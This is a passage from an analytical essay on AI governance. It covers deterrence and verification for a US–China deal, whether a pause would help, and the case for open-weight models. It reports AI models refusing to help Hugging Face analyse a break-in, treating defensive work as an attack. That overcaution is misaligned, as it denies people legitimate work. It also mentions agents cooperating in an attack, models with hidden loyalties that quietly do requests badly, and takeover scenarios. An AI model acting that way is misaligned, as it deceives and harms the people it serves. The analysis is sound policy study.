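They propose two methods, preferably used together. New American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, while China built its own in Canada. If Chinese troops approached an American site, the staff would presumably destroy the chips to prevent their capture. Kokotajlo thinks this is less likely to start a world war than missiles aimed at data centres outside Washington. He doesn't insist on Canada or Mongolia and expects some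 country to accept the role in return for money or influence over AI.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors might detect a violation too late. If an intelligence explosion takes only days, a cheat could copy its new model and methods elsewhere before losing the data centres. Kokotajlo's public logs would quickly reveal misuse of a declared site, unless the cheat had found a way to falsify them. Destroying the data centres might also take too long, since the cheat could disable the code system and fly in troops to defend the buildings. Once a third power such as Europe reached the frontier, the United States could not put all of Europe's data centres within its own reach and would have to trust China to destroy some of them.

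The most serious doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. Plan A requires a government to attack even though it expects retaliation, whereas under nuclear deterrence the fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking.

Suppose the United States cheats in 2040. If China does nothing, it keeps its data centres and has a little over half as much computing power as the United States. If China attacks, both countries lose what they have built under the deal and are left with the chips they set aside at the start. China's reserve has only a tenth as much computing power as the American one, so attacking would wreck China's own economy and leave it further behind.

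By 2040, in this scenario, robots could quickly rebuild chip factories, and the factories could replace destroyed data centres. To prevent a fast restart, each side would also have to destroy the other's factories and robots, which would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to loosen controls on chip sales, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

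A government might still attack if it were convinced that the alternative was extinction, but it would have to remain convinced through changes of leader and years without a disaster. Forethought suggests leaving the decision to reliable AI systems that would bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a faulty sensor could then trigger an attack that destroyed a large part of the world economy. Governments would also have to hand an enormous military decision to AI before they had learned how to make AI safe.

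### Freezing hardware instead

An alternative is to do the opposite by freezing the construction of data centres and chip factories while letting software advance slowly. If such an agreement broke down, the world would have no large stock of extra chips to use in a sudden race.

*Plan A* takes this option seriously in its suggestions for further work and says it would be easier to enforce than the original. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought heavily limiting the supply of computing power could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That is far more than the delay model gives for frozen compute at current rates of algorithmic progress, so the commenter's estimate depends on a chip shortage sharply slowing research.

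Freezing hardware gives up both advantages of Plan A's approach. With a fixed amount of computing power, developers may have to improve AI by using smaller models that reason in a form people can't read, which would make any bad intentions the models have harder to detect. Because progress would come from software, more of it would also leak to covert projects.

Governments could reduce the leaks by tightening security, favouring algorithms that help only very large projects, or designing software to run well only on licensed developers' special chips. None of these measures is certain to work.

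Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first because that choice is easier to reverse. If software turned out to be too risky, governments could allow more construction, though building would take time. If they built thousands of data centres and then found they could not verify them, they would have to destroy very valuable property. This is a good argument for starting with a freeze while verification is unproven, but it gets weaker if unreadable reasoning turns out to be the more immediate danger.

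Plan A would also help China catch up. In its scenario, China's computing power rises from a tenth of America's to more than half, and published research closes the gap in methods. Forethought fears that if the agreement then broke down, China could win the race that followed, leaving one dictator in control of the world. A hardware freeze would preserve more of America's lead, so China would be less likely to agree to it.

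### Diplomacy up to December 2026

The two governments have agreed on very little so far, though in 2024 they accepted that humans, not AI, should control decisions about nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues treat that agreement as a starting point. In their proposal, the governments would start by promising not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, banks or hospitals. They would then set up secure lines between officials and warn each other of large training runs, and would negotiate limits only after that.

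China has asked for more international cooperation on AI, but mostly for purposes other than a halt. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation that would emphasise sharing the technology with poorer countries. A rule that let countries share today's models might fit this position, but one that froze American and Chinese positions in the AI race would be harder for Beijing to accept.

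The United States and China still disagreed after their talks in July 2026, even on the narrower question of distillation. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* had urged President Trump to use Xi Jinping's planned September visit to the United States to negotiate a cap on data centres, and compared the opportunity to Nixon's trip to China. By early December, the two countries still had no agreement to limit training runs or data centres.

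China might have good reasons to accept a deal. Astral Codex Ten notes that China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and that its leaders also have to worry about social disruption and loss of control. But those same reasons would make a tie less attractive to American politicians who want to win the race.

Britain has proposed a broader and milder agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants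 international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The compact would not halt AI development, because its four topics do not include a limit on chips or training. Independent checks could still give inspectors useful practice, but Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is not in the G20. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could still take part, since it already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

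Plan A puts the chance that its plan, or something like it, will happen at 5% to 20%. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he partly regrets making a deal with China the first step. He would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and approach China if it raced ahead. He also wants governments and companies to pay for verification equipment now, because a president who decided to seek a deal in 2028 could not wait two years for engineers to develop it.

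## Deciding whether a pause would do more harm than good

Even if governments could impose a pause and make most developers obey it, the world might end up worse off than if they had done nothing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways in which a pause, or even a failed campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if people demand a pause and no disaster follows, the public may ignore their next warning. Badly designed rules could also keep safety staff busy with paperwork that doesn't reduce risk.

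### Safety research without better models

In 2023, opponents of a pause argued that alignment researchers need capable models to study. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, these researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy problems. Much of that work proved irrelevant to the models developers later built. The opponents expected a pause to bring back those conditions. Others replied that the newer, more practical research might be less successful than it looked, since training a chatbot to behave nicely may not change its goals.

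Amodei agrees with the pause's opponents about 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are completely different, and calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gained an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and researchers used that time well.

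Amodei's company was building frontier models in 2023, so he had an interest in believing that a pause made little sense then. But the attack on Hugging Face supports his view of the present, since researchers can now study why the agents cooperated, and they would still have today's models during a pause. The objection now depends on how closely future models will resemble current ones. If developers switch to a very different design, much of what researchers learn during a pause may not apply to the new models.

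### Chips and methods that pile up

An overhang can cancel much of the delay that a pause gains. With chip capacity growing 2.5-fold a year and methods improving sixfold, effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year. If g is the yearly growth of whatever keeps piling up during the pause, then:

share of the pause lost at the restart = ln g / ln 15

The table applies this to a two-year pause. It assumes that developers can use everything they have stored up as soon as the pause ends.

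| What grows during the pause | g | Progress recovered at the restart | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | None | 24 months |
| Chips | 2.5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Chips, and methods at a reduced rate of 2 | 5 | 14 months | 10 months |
| Chips, and methods at the full rate of 6 | 15 | 24 months | None |

The sudden jump may matter more than the lost delay. In the third row, people would face 14 months of progress at once, without having lived with the intermediate models. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists this as one way restraint could do more harm than good. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Bostrom adds an extreme case, in which the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control them any more.

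A government can reduce the overhang by limiting chip production as well as training, and by ending the pause in steps. Carlsmith would prefer rules that make developers meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, so that the race doesn't resume all at once. The overhang is therefore a very good argument against a pause that covers only training and ends on a fixed date, but a much weaker one against a gradual scheme, as long as the scheme doesn't collapse halfway.

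### Work that moves elsewhere

A pause holds back only the developers who obey it, and they may be the most careful ones. Carlsmith calculates how long a project outside the pause would need to catch up with the leading developers if they stopped advancing, using an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. A project with 10% of the leaders' compute would need a little over two years, and one with 1% would need about four and a half. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, they would need 15 and 31 months.

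These times assume that the project starts with the leaders' best methods and keeps improving them at the usual speed. That is unlikely if most researchers have stopped and experiments have to run on a few hidden chips. If methods improved only twofold a year, the waits would be 3.3 and 6.6 years. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending AI for at least a few years. Those years would also be the most valuable for alignment research, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

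This objection limits how long a pause should last, but it doesn't show that every pause is a mistake. A government can end the pause, or loosen it, before the strongest outsider catches up. Exempting national security work would be more troubling. Bostrom warns that it could push AI work from companies into the military, which would be less open, more interested in destructive uses and perhaps less competent at alignment.

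### Intrusive enforcement and bans that never end

One opponent in the 2023 debate estimated a 30% to 40% chance of tyranny if a global ban worked, and a 1% to 2% chance of extinction from a failure of alignment. If tyranny and extinction are equally bad, those figures make a ban far worse than the danger it prevents. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% could accept the same estimate of tyranny and still support a ban. A defender of regulation replied that countries had contained nuclear weapons fairly well without creating a world government.

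Carlsmith finds limits on chips somewhat frightening and limits on algorithms much more so. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was improving algorithms, governments would need a surveillance system that he calls "extremely scary in itself".

It is also hard to settle who could allow development to resume after a pause. Within one country, a regulator can judge whether an AI is safe without controlling it, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building them. But rival countries have no neutral body that they would all trust with their secrets, so they might have to share their methods or merge their projects. A single merged project would give a few people great power. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and setting expiry dates for their powers.

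Whether a pause ever ends depends largely on the standard for lifting it. Carlsmith criticises people who demand a formal proof of safety or an extremely broad consensus, because the world faces other dangers while it waits. This objection applies most strongly to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because it could last for decades and restricts research as well as chips. It applies much less to a limit on chips that lasts a few years.

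### Deaths from delayed medicine

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each day of delay would result in many deaths it could have prevented. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who must choose between a risky operation and dying of the disease. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

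His simplest model counts only people who are alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The limit drops to 33% if success would give people 60 years instead of 1,400. But both limits come from comparing building superintelligence today with never building it. A pause adds the option of building it later, when it may be safer.

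To judge that option, compare the risk that people run during a year of waiting with the risk that a year of safety work removes. The following example takes its first two inputs from Carlsmith, and all of them are assumptions:

- 0.75% of people die each year, or 60 million out of 8 billion.
- There is a 0.1% chance each year of some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, that kills everyone.
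- Safe superintelligence would immediately end both kinds of death.
- If developers built superintelligence today, there would be a 20% chance that it killed everyone.
- Each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

In the first year of delay, the risk from superintelligence falls from 20% to 18%, which saves 160 million lives on average. The delay also loses 60 million lives to ordinary causes and an average of 8 million to other catastrophes, so the first year saves 92 million lives overall. Each further year saves fewer lives, and from the tenth year on, waiting loses more lives than it saves, so the best delay is nine years.

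The table varies the last two assumptions. Its final column leaves out ordinary deaths and shows only what would give humanity the best chance of surviving, which matters most to someone who cares mainly about future generations.

| Risk today | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 9 years | 29 years |
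| 20% | 50% | 4 years | 7 years |
| 20% | 3% | None | About 60 years |
| 2% | 10% | None | 7 years |
| 50% | 10% | About 17 years | 38 years |

For people alive today, a pause makes little sense if safety research is very slow, and a short pause is enough if it is very fast. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his more detailed models, where the best delay is usually less than ten years. He also finds that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want superintelligence soon, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

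Carlsmith considers ignoring future people a glaring moral omission. He thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile in an ideal world, because safety research would need to reduce risk by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to justify it. He doubts that research could keep reducing risk at that rate for decades.

The assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths at once favours speed. If it prevented only half of ordinary deaths, about half as many people would die because of the wait. The toll would also be lower if today's AI kept improving medicine during a pause. The share of risk removed by each year of waiting is also an assumption, and nobody has measured it. Someone who wants a pause because AI is dangerous has to explain why the danger would fall during the pause.

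### A pause that becomes permanent

Investors might not return after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, wolajacy (2026) argues that only rising investment and steady improvements in chips drive AI progress. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", after which only improvements in chips would drive progress. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

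A freeze on training compute would leave out algorithmic progress, which now contributes more to AI capabilities than computing power does. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, effective compute would still grow a thousandfold in about four years. Losing investment would slow research but probably not stop it everywhere, and companies could keep earning money from existing models during a pause.

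*Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) argues that if AI development were paused, the risk of it not restarting for an extremely long time would be low, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. Grace compares fearing a permanent pause to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out in case you can never get warm again.

Paused research may take a long time to resume, as the three-decade US ban on strep A vaccine trials shows. A permanent worldwide stop seems unlikely, but a pause meant to last two years could easily last ten. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would reduce that risk.

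The fear of an investment collapse partly conflicts with the fear of an overhang. If investors stop buying chips, few chips will pile up. If companies keep buying them for customers, the overhang grows but the industry survives. A pause could still cause some of each problem, but critics can't assume the worst case of both.

### "Pause to do what?"

In his September reply to Sanders, Patel opposed an immediate pause more strongly than his famous question suggests. Tech Times UK quotes him as saying that pausing right away "would increase the risk of AI takeover". He warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain and that computing infrastructure would keep growing during it. But he would support a pause to make sure the AI systems about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors.

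Paul Christiano, a later guest of Patel's who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, proposed a purpose for a pause that is easier to check. He wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his argument that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. A government could test the companies' security by hiring experts to try to steal the weights.

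Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would serve this diplomatic purpose even if alignment research made little progress, but Lifland doesn't say how many months of failed talks should pass before research resumes.

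Patel has since backed a kind of pause himself. Yedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, reports that Patel supports Amodei's proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model to train its successor. Patel wants the period to start only when the company releases the model to the public. He reasons that letting a model help build a more powerful one is riskier than letting customers use it, so a company that isn't confident enough to release a model shouldn't use it to train the next one. The wait would also give outsiders time to find faults the company missed.

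These proposals show that a pause can have a purpose, but each purpose requires a different rule. Companies can improve their security without stopping alignment research, while alignment researchers may need large numbers of chips that a simple ban would deny them. A bill that stops all work until a regulator is satisfied needs to specify what would satisfy the regulator and who will do the necessary work in the meantime.

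### Pausing now or at the last safe moment

Bostrom would often move quickly until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligence, then pause before deploying it fully, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers could study the actual system and use it to help with their work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years of more moderate progress. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years.

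This depends on the system being safe enough to study. As the July attack showed, a dangerous model may do harm before anyone decides to deploy it. Tests may also fail to reveal the danger. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would then pass each test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 90% of the time, so it would be hard to tell them apart with only a few tests.

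A simple comparison shows what someone gains or loses by waiting. Suppose that political support is enough for only one pause, and that safety researchers achieve k times as much per month if it starts later, because they have better models. Suppose also that a pause that starts too late achieves nothing. Waiting is then the better choice only if:

chance of missing the moment < 1 − 1/k

If later research is three times as productive, delaying a pause is better as long as the chance of missing the opportunity is below two thirds. If it is only 25% more productive, that chance has to be below 20%. Amodei opposes a pause, but his argument that today's models are already very informative therefore weakens the case for delaying one.

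Experts disagree widely about how soon superintelligence could arrive. Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, someone will within a year have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. If that would be too late for a pause, waiting a year is justified only if research would be more than 1.5 times as productive by then. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, puts the chance at about 20%.

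Public opinion is a reason to wait. The headline quotation from that debate is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", and Bostrom worries that people who see an early pause as pointless will refuse a later one that they need. But most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, and an intelligence explosion could be over by then, so a government that wants to pause late has to pass the law and train the inspectors early. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and it is worthwhile even for someone who hopes never to pause.

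### How much a well-run slowdown might be worth

One of Plan A's authors thinks doing useful safety work during a slowdown matters more than how long the slowdown lasts. He suggests three ways to use the time: having AI systems help with safety research as much as possible, studying models similar to the ones that will eventually be dangerous, and choosing safer designs even when they are less efficient. He thinks five years used this way might reduce the risk far more than a ten-year pause begun while models were still weak.

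He has also estimated the chance of a "great future" in three cases:

| Case | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A and is well run | 95% |
| Ten-year slowdown through harsh compute caps, with no exception for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

On these figures, running a slowdown well adds 45 percentage points, more than the 30 points a crude slowdown adds over doing nothing. He thinks a simple slowdown is probably still better than none, but one that starts too early or works badly could make things worse by using up political support, wasting a lead over rivals or leaving more chips for a later race.

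The estimates help explain why he prefers one plan to another. A government can't use them to work out how much safer a slowdown would make the world, because they are one person's judgements about events that have never happened, and he helped to write the plan that scores 95%. Someone who believes that failed alignment has only a 1% or 2% chance of causing extinction would probably start well above 20%, so a slowdown could add much less.

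The 95% also applies only if the plan stays on course for ten years, and another Plan A author gives the deal only about a 50% chance of doing so. If a collapse left the world no worse off than never slowing down, the overall chance of a great future would be 57.5%. If a collapse always ended in disaster, it would be 47.5%. Both are still far above the 20% chance without a slowdown.

A crude slowdown has much less room for failure. With the same risk of collapse, it would give between a 25% and 35% chance of a great future. If a collapse always ended in disaster, a crude slowdown would be worse than no slowdown unless it had more than a 40% chance of lasting the full ten years.

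## Assessing the reasons for distributing capable models widely

Most of the restrictions discussed so far would leave the strongest models with a few companies and governments, at least for a while. Some people consider this the greater danger. They want developers to distribute capable models widely, usually by publishing the weights, and they give five main reasons:

- Power: if only a few companies or states hold strong AI, they can dominate everyone else.
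- Defence: more people will use good tools to protect systems than to attack them.
- Scrutiny: outsiders find faults that a developer misses.
- Independence: people who run a model on their own machines own it, and nobody can cut them off.
- Futility: someone else will release a similar model anyway, so a developer that holds back only loses influence.

People often conflate the reasons for distributing capable models widely, but evidence for one may not support another. For instance, a small model on a laptop gives its owner independence, but not the power to match a company with a million chips.

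### The open-weights letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, gives all five reasons in some form. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance, prompted the letter. By August 3, Microsoft had counted more than 270 signers, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

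The signers argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and that the resulting competition lowers prices. They admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think closed models are risky too, since outsiders can't detect their failures. They ask the US government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter shows what the industry wants, but it contains no data, so it is weaker evidence that the industry is right.

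Many signers would profit from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips for running downloaded models, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent them out. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face would have more models to host. Dozens of other signers build products on models and would like those models to be cheap. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, says open models are a lifeline for academic research, including his own.

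The letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing a model. OpenAI signed it and still keeps its best models closed. Meta has gone further. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported in August that the company was publishing the weights of its Muse Glimmer model and would soon publish those of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later, Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Some US officials were reportedly considering forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models. Amodei thinks such a ban would address neither of his main fears, because an authoritarian government could build a more powerful model and never release it, and terrorists or criminals who misuse a model are unlikely to be the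 legitimate American businesses the ban would bind. He wants tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Such tests could still amount to a ban on the strongest open models. *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a model must pass the test to be released, and any model with removable safeguards fails, then no open model above a certain capability could be released.

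Anthropic also has a commercial interest. The Next Web quoted a critic who thinks the company is reluctant about open weights because they compete "with their corporate economic strategy". In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's complaint about distillation hard to understand from an industry that has faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. Because both sides have money at stake, their arguments have to be judged on their premises.

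### Whether released weights spread power

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse, just as nobody can with a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee of safety will therefore limit the public to a narrow service, while people inside the company keep access to the full model. If AI becomes very powerful, those insiders will have a huge advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them. Others will try to steal the weights or take over the companies that hold them. Howard feared a world of "haves" and "have-nots", in which the haves use their models to build better ones.

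His argument holds only if AI becomes extremely powerful, the full model is worth far more than a service based on it, and releasing the weights closes most of that gap.

The assumption about powerful AI looks stronger than it did when Howard wrote. He thought society had time, and cited an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Even Erdil, the more sceptical participant in Patel's debate, now puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20%.

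There is also a good case that a service is worth much less than the full model. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, explains why a subscription gives people little power. The model can refuse a request or quietly do it badly. The company can train it to have hidden loyalties, and a government can secretly order the company to do so. In a constitutional crisis, the company and the government would control the AI, regardless of its published rules. Business customers also depend on few suppliers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of AI service use in American companies' live software. Its author works for Reflection, an open-weight developer that signed the letter.

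The weak point in the case for wide distribution is that releasing a model's weights removes the advantage of having a better model but leaves the advantage of having more chips. Anyone can copy weights for free, but running them takes chips. If every chip can run the same number of copies, a university with 1,000 H100-equivalents can run one copy for every 5,000 that Google can run on its 5 million. The university also can't afford to train the next model, though a release would let it retrain the current one and use it without anyone's permission.

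Howard expected volunteers to overcome the shortage by pooling their gaming computers, which he said had more total capacity than the world's AI chips. But AI computing capacity has since grown about 3.3-fold a year, or more than fiftyfold overall, and gaming hardware has probably not kept up.

Mark Zuckerberg made a newer version of the argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but that trials would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. This assumes that the lawyers are equally good and that each does what its client wants. But a rich litigant could pay for a thousand copies working for a month. Platformer also objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power, when people may not be able to control these systems at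 all. If nobody can control a model, distributing it widely doesn't balance power between its users.

Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, by David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that open access and authoritarian control are not the only options, because elected governments can regulate AI without keeping it for themselves. This is a fair answer in a country with independent courts, but it will not reassure someone whose main fear is the government.

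### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

The aftermath of the July attack is his best evidence. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts how Hugging Face first tried to investigate the break-in with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack as launching one. Hugging Face then turned to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and made progress. But a closed model with looser safeguards for vetted defenders could have done the same job. Anthropic offers some organisations this kind of access through Project Glasswing.

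The history of software security also offers some support for wide distribution. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that automatic tools have for years found software flaws far faster than people. Anyone can download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful, as when viruses first spread across the internet and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

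Having more defenders than attackers isn't enough, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers with the model have an independent 50% chance of finding each one. If each flaw has a 99% chance of being repaired first, the attackers still have a 39% chance of finding at least one that remains. If each has a 99.9% chance, that drops to 5%. Large software companies may get close to the 99.9% rate, since they can send one repair to millions of machines. Hospitals, schools and small power companies often install repairs late, and a free model wouldn't provide the staff they need to use it.

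The claim that defenders gain more than attackers from a released model is even harder to support in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, replies that an attacker also needs laboratory access, equipment and practical skill, and that governments should strengthen those barriers directly. This is good advice whether or not models are released openly, but Frank's reply shows only that bioterrorism is difficult, not that defenders gain more from release. Wroe notes that Zuckerberg makes an exception for biological threats, and asks how reliable wide release can be as a defence against hacking if the most dangerous use needs an exemption.

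Zuckerberg's argument about defence also conflicts with his argument about power. He expects society to stay safe because its defenders, including the police and the military, will have more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models. If so, safety depends on the state having an advantage, and someone who wants open weights as protection against the state can't also rely on that advantage for protection against criminals.

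### What outsiders can find

A researcher who has a model's weights can retrain it, examine its internal calculations and repeat an experiment years later without asking the developer. The letter compares this to open-source software, where thousands of programmers find and fix flaws.

The comparison with open-source software holds better for finding faults than for repairing them. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source software can usually see which lines cause it, and users install the corrected version. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code, and a developer can't make people replace the old copy. Wroe adds that security experts worry mainly about deliberate misuse. A user who wants a model without safeguards will keep the unsafe version.

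Open weights protect against some risks of relying on a single supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that if many products use the same model, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. More developers would mean more variety, but if everyone downloads the same free model, its flaws will be just as widespread.

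Many of the most important questions concern how a developer trained the model, which the weights don't reveal. In the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR staff member describes assessing risks at several AI companies from outside. METR had to justify each question in advance and could not ask a company to describe its training in detail. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss the answers. A friend of the staff member compared the exercise to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Access to the weights would have helped somewhat, but training records would have answered more of METR's questions.

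### Owning the model

The strongest evidence for independence as a reason to distribute models widely is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, when every customer lost access at once. People who run a model on their own machines don't face that risk.

Dissidents have more at stake than most customers. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines an activist who has to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions and a government can demand them. She also may not have a bank card the company accepts. A downloaded model solves both problems. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, so he knows these needs first-hand. But he concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need.

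Businesses care more about cost and reliability. Frank describes a founder whose personal AI bill fell from $800 a month to nothing, and a company, Lindy, that replaced Claude Sonnet with the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Brookings adds that a car or a rescue drone can't always wait for an answer from a distant data centre.

These benefits depend on a person having hardware that can run a good enough model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open models fit on a personal device but others need specialised hardware. Someone who rents that hardware depends on a cloud company instead of an AI company, and the cloud company can also read her data or close her account. Renting is still an improvement, because she can move the same model to another host.

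Ownership also covers only the version she has. A developer that publishes its weights this year can keep next year's model closed, in which case her copy will keep working but will fall behind newer models.

### Whether others will release anyway, and who pays

Frank argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does, so restricting American developers would achieve little. Hedlin lists the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open models. He wants the United States to develop safer open models so that it doesn't leave their development to China. Chinese leaders also see political value in openness. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai this year.

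This is a good argument for releasing a model that is no more capable than the ones people can already download. Such a release would add few new dangers and might win users from Chinese developers. The argument doesn't justify releasing a frontier model, because nobody else has released one as capable. According to Hedlin, the leading open models were four to seven months behind frontier models on hacking in July, so a company that published its best model would give attackers those hacking capabilities that much sooner.

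The argument that others will release capable models anyway depends on someone continuing to pay for training them. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million. Open-source software survives largely on volunteer work, but Artzi points out that volunteer work can't cover the hardware and electricity for a training run. Z.ai lost almost $500 million in 2025 on revenue of about $107 million.

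Some developers can afford to give models away because they earn money elsewhere, as Meta does from advertising and Nvidia from chips. They will continue as long as it helps their main business. Brookings thinks specialised open-weight companies could earn money from hosting and custom versions, and cites Linux and Android as precedents. But it acknowledges that investors have put far less into these companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

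The Chinese state could pay for open models, and Artzi suspects that its industrial policy already supports the companies developing them. But ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported in April that the state had put hundreds of billions into chip hardware and had only begun to help AI developers, which were short of money and turning to closed models to attract investors. That shift is incomplete, since Chinese companies have continued to release strong open models, including Kimi K3.

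Distillation makes models cheaper to develop. If open developers are distilling closed models, as they have been accused of doing, then Artzi says open models are free-riding on closed developers' spending. In that case, a slowdown at the closed companies would also slow the open ones, and the claim that others will release capable models anyway would be true only of capabilities that closed models already have.

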